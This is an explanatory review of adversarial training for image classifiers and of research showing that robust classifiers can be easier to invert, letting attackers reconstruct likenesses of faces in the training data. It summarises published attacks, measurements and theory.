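# Adversarial robustness and vulnerability to model inversion

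## Model inversion and adversarial training

An image classifier learns from images labeled with the right answers to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as kinds of animal or the names of people. Two ways to attack a classifier are well studied. One is to make an *adversarial example*, an input changed so slightly that people see no difference but the classifier gives a different answer. The other is *model inversion*, in which an attacker who has the trained classifier but none of its training images reconstructs what the training data for a class look like, which is a face if each class is a person.

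Developers usually protect classifiers against adversarial examples with *adversarial training*, in which they generate such examples during training and label them with the correct class. There is evidence that this makes model inversion easier, so the gain in security comes with a loss of privacy. The size of the effect, and in some tests its direction, depends on the attack and on who or what judges the reconstructions.

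### One calculation, two attacks

For each image, a classifier computes one raw number per class and converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The *loss* for a class is the negative logarithm of its score. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its weights, until the loss for the correct class is low across the training images.

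An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture instead. The attacker first computes how fast the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. Reversing the signs of these rates gives the *input gradient* for the class, which is the direction in which to change the pixels to raise the score fastest. Computing it for all pixels takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but it requires the weights. An attack by someone who has the weights is a *white-box attack*, and the classifier under attack is the *target model*.

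Suppose the attacker wants the model to mistake a photograph x for some wrong class t. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write the problem this way, with L for the loss:

find the x′ that minimises L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The *perturbation budget* ε is, in the most common version, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A typical budget is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale that runs from 0 to 255. For model inversion in its simplest form, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, write:

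find the x̂ that minimises L(x̂, c)

where c is the class the attacker wants to see. Delete the budget from the first problem and it becomes the second. Both attackers follow the input gradient downhill on the loss. One starts from a real photograph and must stay close to it, while the other starts from a blank image or noise and can go anywhere.

That difference in freedom changes what counts as success. The maker of an adversarial example does not care what the change looks like and would prefer it to be invisible. In model inversion, the accumulated change is the output, and it is useful only if the gradients look to people like features of the class rather than noise, a property known as *perceptually aligned gradients*.

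### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training image with correct class y, δ for a change to the image, S for the set of changes within the budget, and E for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack that finds the permitted change which raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images.

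The inner attack follows the gradient of the loss for the *correct* class to increase that loss. A one-step version moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. The stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back within it. At every training step, the developer runs this attack against the current weights and then updates the weights on the altered images.

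In theory, the inner problem could be intractable, since the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images and found peaks of nearly equal height, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that a model trained against projected gradient descent would resist any other attack that relies on gradients alone. The experiments support this conjecture but don't rule out isolated higher peaks.

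*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly after the worst change an attack finds within a stated budget. A weak attack makes any model look robust because it misses changes that would cause errors. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated figures to how researchers ran projected gradient descent. One cause was a fixed step size. Another was the loss. When a model is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient of the loss shrinks until computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

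AutoAttack tests robustness with four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set the step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that does not flatten out when a model's raw scores are large. The third searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and requires only the model's scores. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

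Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components and, for 48 of them, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, and one defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Mądry and colleagues' model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

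AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, used its results for 186 robust models to calculate how much accuracy is lost by making models robust. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation budget of 8/255 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The 98 models in that group average 87.49% and 53.44%. On unaltered images, they trail conventionally trained models of the same or a similar design by an average of 7.59 percentage points.

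### Robust and non-robust features

Why should adversarial training change what a model reveals? The most influential account starts from the patterns a classifier relies on. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

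E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is a *robust feature* if the correlation survives the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *non-robust feature* helps predict the label on ordinary data, but an imperceptible change to the input can reverse its association with that label. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both lower the loss. Adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust features, because the inner maximisation turns them against the correct label and so raises the loss of a model that relies on them.

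To show that non-robust features exist and carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They added a small adversarial change to each CIFAR-10 image that made an ordinary model assign it to another class, t, and then labelled it t, so a dog might be labelled as a cat. When t was chosen at random, a new model trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

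The changes might have added some robust information, and a follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh did find a small amount. A stricter version of the experiment largely answers this objection. The researchers chose t by a fixed rule, so that every dog was labeled a cat. The visible features then consistently pointed to the wrong class and could only lower accuracy on the test images, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

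Another of their experiments is close to model inversion. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until its activations in a model's second-to-last layer matched those for x. With an adversarially trained model, the altered images resembled the originals, and ordinary training on them produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable robustness. With an ordinary model, the altered images still looked more like the starting images, and a person could not see x in them even though the activations matched.

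Not everyone accepts the full theory. Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples can have causes other than non-robust features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than any feature of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are generally useful, because researchers extract them from models trained with labels. Neither objection refutes the claim that matters most for model inversion, that ordinary classifiers can get much of their accuracy from patterns people cannot see.

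### From drug doses to faces

Model inversion began outside computer vision. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, describe a 2014 attack on a formula that recommends a starting dose of the drug warfarin. An attacker who knew a patient's dose and most of the patient's other details could try each possible value of a genetic marker and keep the most probable one.

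Trying every combination of pixel values is impossible for a face image of some 10,000 pixels. Fredrikson and colleagues therefore treated the task as an optimisation problem, starting with an image and following the gradient to maximise the model's confidence in a named person. For simple models this took as little as 1.4 seconds. They then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to use the reconstruction to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest of three models, the workers were right more than 80% of the time, and the skilled ones close to 95%. Song writes in lecture slides on the paper that the face data covered 40 people and that the line-up had five candidates and a "not present" option.

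Struppek and colleagues write that this method, direct search over pixels, "completely fails" on modern deep networks, although it does produce an image with a score close to 1. They explain that deep networks give confident scores to images that look nothing like the class, so an unconstrained search tends to end in something like an adversarial example, but one not made by altering an original image. They list the target model's lack of robustness among the reasons model inversion fails, and in a footnote they propose attacking a robust model to avoid this problem.

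The attack was revived by a *generative prior*, an image generator trained on public data that confines the search to realistic images. The usual choice has been a generative adversarial network. Its generator G turns a list of random numbers (a latent vector z) into a picture G(z), while another part of the network tries to tell these pictures from real ones. Once the two have trained against each other, nearly any latent vector yields a plausible face. The attacker then searches over latent vectors instead of pixels to minimise L(G(z), c).

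*The Secret Revealer* (2019) introduced this approach and used it to invert deep networks at high success rates. It also proves that models with more predictive power are more vulnerable to model inversion, since an attacker exploits the same correlation between features and labels that makes a model accurate. By that argument alone, an adversarially trained model should leak less because it is less accurate.

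Later attacks targeted a whole class rather than a single image. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) describes training a generator using the target model's scores and searching for the mean and spread of each class's latent vectors. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) optimised for both accuracy and diversity, and tested their attack on chest X-rays as well as faces. Both methods take a lot of computation because the first needs a new generator for every target model and the second needs a new fit for every class.

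### The Plug and Play Attack

Struppek and colleagues wanted an attack that works with any generator for the right kind of image, including a downloaded pretrained one. Their Plug and Play Attack uses StyleGAN2, a face generator that converts each latent vector into an intermediate vector and generates the image from that. The attack runs in three stages. The numbers here are for face classifiers.

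The attacker samples 2,000 random latent vectors (5,000 when the target model has more classes), generates a face from each, and runs every face and its mirror image through the target model. For each targeted person, the attacker keeps the 200 vectors with the highest average scores. Many of the resulting faces look nothing like the person, but selecting them keeps the search from starting with vectors that have little chance of success.

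*Optimisation.* The attacker then adjusts each of the 200 intermediate vectors over 50 to 70 rounds. In each round, the generator produces a face from the vector, the attacker randomly crops and resizes the face, the target model scores it, and the gradient flows back through both networks to the vector. The random cropping makes it harder for the search to exploit quirks that depend on exact pixel positions.

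The choice of loss matters a good deal at this stage. With the ordinary loss, the pull on the target class's raw score is proportional to p − 1, where p is the score, and so it fades as p approaches 1. The face stops changing once the model is confident, even if it is the wrong face. Croce and Hein met the same defect at the other end of the process, where a model that starts out confident gives an adversarial attack nothing to work with. Struppek and colleagues replaced the loss with the Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry:

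d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

Here u is the vector of the model's raw scores, rescaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, and v is a vector with 0.9999 for the target class and zero for the rest. Because v has a length of almost 1, the denominator is tiny, and the distance keeps a usable slope at high scores.

By the selection step, the target model gives nearly all 200 faces a score close to 1, so the score no longer separates good reconstructions from bad ones. The attacker randomly crops each face 100 times, more severely than before, averages the model's scores over the crops, and keeps the 50 faces with the highest averages. A face that shows the person still scores high when cropped. In the examples Struppek and colleagues show, the average score of misleading images fell almost to zero.

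The whole procedure takes about five minutes per class on a single graphics processor.

### Measuring leakage on two sets of faces

Most experiments on robustness and model inversion use two collections of celebrity photographs, FaceScrub and CelebA. FaceScrub covers 530 people. Its makers distribute links rather than images, and many of the links no longer work, so Struppek and colleagues could obtain only 37,878 of the 106,863 original images, and some of those were mislabelled. CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, but researchers usually use only the 1,000 people with the most images. That subset has 30,038 images, with 27,034 for training and 3,004 for testing. This gives about 27 training images per person, compared with about 64 for FaceScrub.

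*Leakage* is how much a given attack recovers, by a stated measure. It is only a lower bound on what a model exposes. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) point out in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that low leakage may mean the model is private or merely that the attack failed.

The target model is useless for scoring reconstructions made from it, so researchers train a separate classifier, the *evaluator*, on the same private images. The main measure, *attack accuracy*, is the share of reconstructions for which the evaluator's top prediction is the targeted person. The standard evaluator, an Inception-v3 network, correctly identifies 96.2% of real FaceScrub test images, but its classifications of reconstructions depend on which features it has learned to use.

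By this measure the Plug and Play Attack is very strong. Its accuracy ranged from 89.56% to 95.48% against 13 ordinary models trained on FaceScrub, where guessing would give about 0.2%, and from 73.14% to 82.96% against three CelebA models. Struppek and colleagues also tested the attack on one of the FaceScrub models with parts removed or replaced. Accuracy fell from 93.95% to 80.46% without the final selection, and to 76.02% with the ordinary loss in place of the Poincaré distance.

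Struppek and colleagues also compared the Plug and Play Attack with its predecessors on a single FaceScrub model. It reached 88.46%, compared with 61.63% for the attack by Wang and colleagues and 13.11% for the one from *The Secret Revealer*. The last figure may understate that attack's performance, because its generator was built for much smaller images and Struppek's team had to enlarge it themselves.

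Attack accuracy also depends on the generator, which determines the range of faces the attack can produce, while the target model only guides the search within that range. Replacing the generator with one trained on just 1,336 faces from works of art reduced accuracy to between 73% and 80% on FaceScrub and to between 31% and 40% on CelebA.

*FaceNet distance* is a check that does not depend on the evaluator. FaceNet is a face-recognition network, trained on other data, that converts each picture of a face into a list of numbers so that pictures of the same person are close together. The measure is the distance between a reconstruction and the nearest training image of the person, and a lower distance means more leakage. Struppek and colleagues report the square of this distance, while Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*,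 report the distance itself, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

On FaceScrub, reconstructions from ordinary models had a squared distance of about 0.68 to 0.73 from the nearest real photograph, compared with an average of 0.63 between two real photographs of the same person. The small gap between these figures overstates the attack's success, because only the reconstructions are compared with their nearest photograph rather than an average one.

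### A likeness, not a photograph

None of these attacks aims to reproduce a training image. Struppek and colleagues define an ideal attack as one whose images share the characteristic features of the class, such as hair colour or the distance between the eyes, regardless of background, clothing or style. Their generator could hardly reproduce the training images, because it produces whole heads against a background, while the training images are tightly cropped faces. Recovering a particular record, or establishing that it was in the training data, is a different problem with different attacks.

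For many classifiers, a likeness of a class reveals nothing private. Struppek and colleagues also attacked models that recognise dog breeds, with attack accuracy between 92% and 95%, but thought this probably posed no privacy risk, since anyone can find out what a breed looks like. When a class consists of one person, however, all the training images have that person's face in common, and a good enough likeness identifies him or her as surely as a photograph would.

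Struppek and colleagues give the example of phones that unlock by facial recognition. If the recognition model leaks without a record of whose phone it came from, an attacker may still be able to extract the owner's features and identify the owner. The likeness will often be partial, because a classifier needs to learn only the combination of features that sets one person apart from the others in its training data, and may never learn the rest.

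## Attacks on a robust and an ordinary model side by side

The most direct way to test whether adversarial training makes model inversion easier is to train one classifier with it and one without, and attack both in the same way. *Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to do this. At the time, inverting deep networks seemed nearly impossible. Two years earlier, Shokri and colleagues had tried Fredrikson's method on a network trained on CIFAR-10 and obtained images with no recognisable content. Mejia and colleagues attributed this failure to adversarial examples, as Struppek and colleagues later did.

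### Three models and three attacks

Mejia and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers. Two were ordinary models, a VGG16 and a wide ResNet, both standard deep network designs. The third was a wide ResNet trained adversarially with a perturbation budget of 10/255, slightly more than the usual 8/255.

All the attacks were white-box. The simplest attack started with a uniformly grey image and repeatedly changed the pixels to increase the model's raw score for a class. It had no generative prior, so any likeness in the result had to come from the target model.

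The multi-scale attack borrows a technique from DeepDream, a Google program that exaggerates the patterns a network responds to. The attack shrinks the image, optimises it, then enlarges it and optimises it again, working through four sizes. This sets the coarse shapes before the search can add fine detail.

The last attack used a generative adversarial network trained on CIFAR-10 validation images, which served as the attacker's public data. The generator had to produce images that looked real and that the target model assigned to the requested class.

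### What the attacks recovered

With the plain attack, the ordinary VGG16 produced sharp lines and edges that only faintly resembled the class. Images from the ordinary ResNet were somewhat more recognisable, but fractal repetitions and checkerboard patterns covered them. The robust ResNet produced a single object that stood out clearly from its background.

The ordinary ResNet classified the image as a bird within 3 steps of the attack, while the robust one took 1,136. The attack eventually raised the raw score for "bird" to about 150 on the ordinary ResNet, where training images averaged 11, and 44 on the robust one, where they averaged 7.

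Mejia and colleagues then showed the robust model's bird to the ordinary ResNet, which gave it a score of 21, higher than it gives a typical training image. A search for high-scoring images on the ordinary model doesn't stop at this bird, because meaningless images close to it score much higher. Adversarial training lowers the scores of many of these, and the highest-scoring images that remain look like birds.

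Multi-scale search improved the ordinary models' results but made little difference to the quality of the robust model's images. Starting at low resolution steers the search away from fine adversarial patterns, of which the robust model has few. Among the ordinary models, VGG16 improved more than the ResNet, which still produced trucks with too many wheels and deer with too many antlers. The robust model's images did become more varied, because the attack could now start from random noise without losing the overall shape. Nine attempts at "bird" included what looked like an ostrich and a hummingbird.

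The generative network attack worked poorly against the ordinary models. The generator soon learned to get the desired output from the target model by adding a little noise, and otherwise learned mainly to make realistic images, so its images resembled the public data more than the private data. Mejia and colleagues discuss this attack mainly as a failure on ordinary models, and they base their case for a difference between robust and ordinary models on the other two attacks.

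Even with the robust model, the attack revealed only what the images of a class had in common. Reconstructed planes had blue sky behind them, boats had water and trucks had roads, because these backgrounds recur throughout each class. Dogs appear in many different places in the training images, so the reconstructed dogs had little behind them except contrasting colour. Advertisements on trucks and logos on planes showed up as illegible blurred lines.

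### How much the numbers prove

Mejia and colleagues also tried to measure the leakage. For each reconstruction, they looked for the most similar training image, comparing images by their features in the last convolutional layer of the attacked model. They then calculated the pixel distance between the reconstruction and that training image.

| Target model | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Feature similarity to matched image | Pixel distance to matched image |
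|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG16 | 99.2% | 82.2% | 0.99 | 132.5 |
| Ordinary wide ResNet | 95.7% | 84.9% | 0.78 | 97.1 |
| Robust wide ResNet | 99.7% | 78.5% | 0.85 | 82.4 |

The robust model's reconstructions had the smallest pixel distance from their matches, which agrees with how they looked. The larger the change needed to fool a model, the closer its reconstructions were to their matches. This trend also held for a fourth model, the robust ResNet after only 10 of its 200 passes through the training data.

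These numbers are much less convincing than the pictures. VGG16 has an almost perfect feature similarity but the worst pixel distance. Mejia and colleagues infer that its features barely distinguish images of the same class. If so, the training image picked as "nearest" is almost arbitrary. The matches for the two ResNets were also found using each model's own features, so the three distances depend on different measures of similarity. Using one separate network to find the matches for all three models would have avoided this.

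Network design also seems to matter more than robustness. The two ordinary models differ by 35.4, while the two ResNets differ by only 14.7. Part of the gap between the ResNets may come from cleaner images, since a smooth picture is closer in pixel values to most photographs than one covered in checkerboards.

A more basic problem is that the reconstructions were not compared with images the model had never seen. Suppose a reconstructed bird is at a distance of 82 from the nearest training image. If the nearest bird in an unseen set of the same size is equally close, the reconstruction shows what such birds look like, but nothing specific to the training images. The distance is a sign of memorisation only if the unseen images are clearly further away.

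The matches for the robust model suggest something narrower than "bird", since they all showed the same type, with a blue neck and a black body. The matches for the ordinary models varied in type, pose and background. But even the robust model's result is a likeness of a group rather than of a particular image. Mejia and colleagues conclude that such attacks can reconstruct training images, but they also call for better measures to distinguish recovering a particular image from recovering trends in the data.

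The design in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle and Cherubin, 2022) comes much closer to making this separation. The attacker knows every training image except one and tries to reconstruct the missing image from the model's weights, so each reconstruction can be checked against the real image. Balle and Cherubin showed that this attack works on ordinary classifiers of digits and CIFAR-10 images. Running the same test on a robust and an ordinary model would address the question that Mejia and colleagues left open.

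### One pair of models

Even with perfect measurements, differences in training could affect the comparison. The robust ResNet trained for twice as many passes over the data as the ordinary one and started with a learning rate ten times as high. It also overfitted more, with a gap of 21.2 percentage points between training and validation accuracy, compared with 10.8 for the ordinary model. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how defences against one kind of attack affect a model's exposure to others, reports that overfitting makes training data easier to reconstruct. Some of the extra leakage could therefore come from the training schedule.

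*The Secret Revealer* links higher predictive power to more leakage. By that argument, the robust model should have leaked least, because it had the lowest validation accuracy of the three. The visual results go against this, which makes them more striking, although they come from a single robust model.

A single robust model also can't show how leakage changes with the training budget. *MAGIC* (Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) inverted classifiers to edit images, and compared ordinary, weakly robust and strongly robust ones. A very small budget was enough to give the gradients a visible structure while keeping accuracy close to that of an ordinary model. With strong robustness, the edited images tended to lose fine edges and details. If the same holds for privacy attacks, leakage could rise with the budget and then fall, and the result of a two-model comparison would depend on the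 budget chosen.

### Recovering an image from what the model computes

Attacks that follow gradients can't show whether a robust model is easier to invert only because its gradients are a better guide, or also because it keeps more information about the image. A *decoder*, a network trained to reconstruct an image from a classifier's internal features or outputs, can help because once trained it doesn't need the classifier's gradients.

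Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, trained decoders of the same design to reconstruct images from the features of robust and ordinary classifiers. For a VGG16, robust features raised the average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 18.35 to 21.06 decibels, which corresponds to cutting the mean squared error by nearly half. The robust VGG16 classified images less accurately, at 48.7% compared with 65.0% for the ordinary one. Robust features also gave a large improvement for a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the design that Mejia and colleagues had attacked.

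Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, trained a decoder to reconstruct images from only a classifier's final raw scores, one per class. They tested it on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, using images that neither the decoder nor the classifiers had trained on. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 images and judged the one from the robust ResNet closer to the original 76.5% of the time. The robust model's reconstructions also did better on an automatic measure of perceptual difference, scoring 0.314 against 0.376 for the ordinary model's, where lower means closer to the original.

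Better gradients can't explain that result, so the robust model's scores must contain more recoverable detail. The experiment concerns a leak in which someone who sees the scores for a picture can work out what the picture looked like. It doesn't test whether memorised training data leaks, because the test images were new to the model.

### An attack that only sees scores

*Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a black-box attack that also exploits this kind of leak. The attacker can submit images and read the scores but doesn't have the weights. The attack builds on *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (2019), in which the attacker runs other images through the target model and trains an *inversion network* to turn the scores back into images. The inversion network then reconstructs a private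 image from its scores.

The older attack minimises only the pixel error, and its reconstructions often look right to people but not to classifiers. Zhou and colleagues added a second term:

minimise over I: E[ MSE(x, x̂) + λ · CE(T′(x̂), y) ], where x̂ = I(T(x))

T is the target model, I is the inversion network, MSE is the mean squared pixel error, and λ is a weight. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the classification of the reconstruction differs from y, the target model's scores for the original. Since the attacker can't compute gradients through T, they replace it with a *shadow model* T′, a copy trained on T's outputs. Zhou and colleagues also trained the inversion network on adversarial examples, paired with the wrong scores the target gives them, so that it would learn which small details affect the class.

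Zhou and colleagues tested this on adversarially trained classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 were private, and the attacker had only the digits 5 to 9. The target models with budgets of 0.02 and 0.3, presumably on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, were both 99.7% accurate on unaltered digits. The researchers then measured how many reconstructions an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one could recognise.

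| Training budget | Attack | Recognised by ordinary classifier | Recognised by robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Older attack | 83.9% | 81.0% |
| 0.02 | Zhou and colleagues | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| 0.3 | Older attack | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| 0.3 | Zhou and colleagues | 98.1% | 99.6% |

Leakage was higher at the larger budget for both attacks and both judges. Compared with no defense, adversarial training with a small budget reduced the accuracy of both attacks, and some reconstructed 1s looked like 7s. Zhou and colleagues write only that a large budget "may increase the privacy leakage", and in that case reconstructed 2s looked more like the originals than those from the undefended model.

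The results here also depend on which classifier is used to judge the reconstructions. The ordinary classifier recognised more of them at the small budget, and the robust one recognised more at the large budget.

A large budget helps even an attacker who never uses the gradients. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because a robust model is less sensitive to noise and overfits less, which makes it easier to copy. The attacker can then use the more faithful copy, or shadow model, to train a better inversion network.

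Independent work supports the first half of this. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) copied house-number classifiers by querying them. The originals had similar accuracy, from 96.1% to 96.5%. After 15,000 queries, a copy of the ordinary model reached 57.2% accuracy, while copies of the robust models reached 59.4% to 65.4%. After 50,000 queries, the difference had mostly disappeared, with the copy of the ordinary model at 84.3% and copies of the robust models at 84.1% to 86.8%.

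Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) presented *AMULET*, a software library for testing how defences interact with other risks. They found that copies often agreed more closely with their originals as the training budget grew. On one face dataset, agreement rose from 88% to nearly 100%. But the originals lost accuracy at the same time, so the attacker was copying a less accurate model.

Easier copying can't be the whole explanation, because the older attack improved from 83.9% to 93.2% without a shadow model. Teterwak and colleagues found that a robust model's scores carry more detail about the input, which would explain the improvement in both attacks. Neither idea explains why leakage fell at the small budget. Zhou and colleagues do not report how much results vary across repeated training runs for this experiment, so the fall could be due to chance. Results on five simple digits are also weak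 evidence about faces.

*Robust Privacy* (2026) argues the opposite, that robustness can protect against inversion. Many black-box attacks make small changes to an image and measure how the scores or predicted class change. If the released prediction is guaranteed to stay the same throughout a neighbourhood of the input, small changes within it give these attacks no information. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee, and an inversion network, once trained, needs only one set of scores. Both arguments could therefore be right about the attacks they address.

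### Few other comparisons

Direct comparisons are still rare. *SoK* lists data reconstruction as easier after adversarial training, but cites only two papers. Waheed and colleagues include Fredrikson's inversion attack in their library, but they test adversarial training against only one privacy risk, the inference of hidden attributes such as race or sex. In the newest comparison, Smith and colleagues attack high-resolution face classifiers, some of them adversarially trained.

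## Theory: why a robust model's gradients show what a class looks like

A made-up example illustrates how adversarial training can make a classifier's gradient show what a class looks like. It is adapted from a model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018).

### One visible feature and 400 faint ones

Each input is a list of 401 numbers, or features, and belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 with equal probability. People can see the first feature, which has mean y, but not the other 400, which each have mean 0.1y. Every feature has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

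A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a raw score s, and picks the class from the sign of s. When the features are independent and equally noisy, the most accurate weights are proportional to the means. With enough data, ordinary training therefore gives the visible feature a weight of 1 and each faint feature a weight of 0.1. The classifier is right whenever y·s is positive, and for these weights:

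mean of y·s = 1 × 1 + 400 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5

variance of y·s = 1² + 400 × 0.1² = 5

Its accuracy is Φ(5/√5) = Φ(2.24) = 98.7%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

The gradient of s is the list of weights. Its squared length is also 5, with 1 coming from the visible feature and 4 from the faint features. So 80% of the squared length comes from features that people cannot see, and an attacker who follows the gradient from a blank input makes mostly invisible changes.

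An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.2 does the most damage by moving each one 0.2 away from the correct class. This lowers y·s by 0.2 × (1 + 400 × 0.1) = 8.2, so its mean falls from 5 to −3.2. The variance stays the same, so accuracy under attack is Φ(−3.2/√5) = Φ(−1.43) = 7.6%. The faint features account for 8.0 of the 8.2 because the attacker can reverse all 400 at once, changing each one's mean from 0.1 to −0.1.

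Adversarial training fits the weights to these attacked inputs. A positive weight on a faint feature now lowers the average of y·s and adds noise. A negative weight lowers the average further, because the attacker then pushes the feature the other way. The best weight on a faint feature is therefore zero, which leaves only the visible feature, with a mean of 1 on ordinary inputs and 0.8 on attacked ones. Accuracy on ordinary inputs falls to Φ(1) = 84.1%, accuracy under attack rises to Φ(0.8) = 78.8%, and the gradient lies entirely on the visible feature.

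A classifier could also use the faint features alone. Then y·s has a mean of 4 and a variance of 4, which gives an accuracy of Φ(4/√4) = Φ(2) = 97.7%. This classifier is much more accurate than the robust one on ordinary inputs, but under attack its accuracy falls to Φ(−2) = 2.3%. Its gradient contains nothing a person could see.

The training budget ε determines how much of the gradient comes from the visible feature. The best weight for each feature is proportional to its mean minus ε, or zero if that is negative. At ε = 0.05, the weights of the visible feature and each faint feature are in the ratio 0.95 to 0.05, and the faint features' share of the squared gradient falls from 80% to 53%. Their share is zero once ε reaches 0.1. At ε = 1, the attacker can cancel the visible feature too, which leaves the classifier with nothing to learn from.

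The weights also determine how much someone can learn about an input from its score. Within a class, the visible feature accounts for all the variation in the robust classifier's score but only a fifth of it in the ordinary classifier's, so anyone who sees the robust score can work out the visible feature exactly. This fits what Teterwak and colleagues found, which is that people can recover more of a picture from a robust network's scores than from an ordinary network's.

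The example is limited because it stipulates which features people can see, and because its gradient is the same at every input, unlike a neural network's. The ordinary classifier also gives the visible feature ten times the weight of any faint one, so an attacker who checked the weights one by one would notice the visible feature. In a photograph, visible and faint patterns share the same pixels, so checking pixels one by one would not separate them.

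### From the example to trained networks

In the original model, the visible feature equals the class with probability p instead of varying continuously. Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit on the robust accuracy of every classifier, linear or not. If a classifier has accuracy 1 − δ on ordinary inputs, and the budget is at least twice the mean of the faint features, its robust accuracy is at most δ·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. More data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is in the data distribution.

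That theorem is about which classifiers can exist and doesn't cover which one training finds. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025) studies how a two-layer convolutional network learns. In its model, each image consists of patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, and many contain a weak, non-robust one. Li and Li proved that under ordinary training the network learns mainly the non-robust features and ends with nearly perfect accuracy on ordinary images but almost zero accuracy under attack.

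Adversarial training starts the same way in their model. But once the network relies heavily on the non-robust features, the attack cancels them and they stop growing. The robust features keep growing and eventually dominate. In a simulation with one robust patch and 15 non-robust ones, the change came at about the 150th of 1,000 passes through the data. The proof assumes a one-step attack, but Li and Li saw the same contrast between ordinary and adversarial training in deeper networks trained on digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10.

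Their ordinary network resembles the classifier that uses only faint features, and inverting such a classifier would give an attacker nothing visible. Real face classifiers must use both visible and invisible patterns, like the ordinary classifier in the worked example, because the Plug and Play Attack recovers recognisable faces from ordinary models about nine times out of ten.

### Gradients that look like the class

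Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradients of real networks to show how strongly each pixel affects the loss. For ordinary networks, the plots looked like noise. For adversarially trained ones, they followed edges and other features that people use to recognise objects. The researchers did this for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, and only scaled and clipped the gradients for display.

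They then followed the gradients much further than an adversarial example requires. On CIFAR-10 they allowed each pixel to change by 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the limit used in training. Images made with the robust models often looked like members of another class, while those made with ordinary models looked like noisy versions of the original. This matters for model inversion, which also moves far from the training images. Adversarial training controls the model's behaviour only within a small distance of each training image, so it doesn't guarantee that the gradients stay meaningful further away, but these experiments suggest that they often do.

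Tsipras and colleagues explain the effect through human perception. People ignore tiny changes to pixels, and adversarial training forces the model to ignore them too. The changes that still affect the model's answer are then more likely to be ones people notice. Tsipras and colleagues describe their experiments as exploratory, and their explanation does not cover which visible features the model will use.

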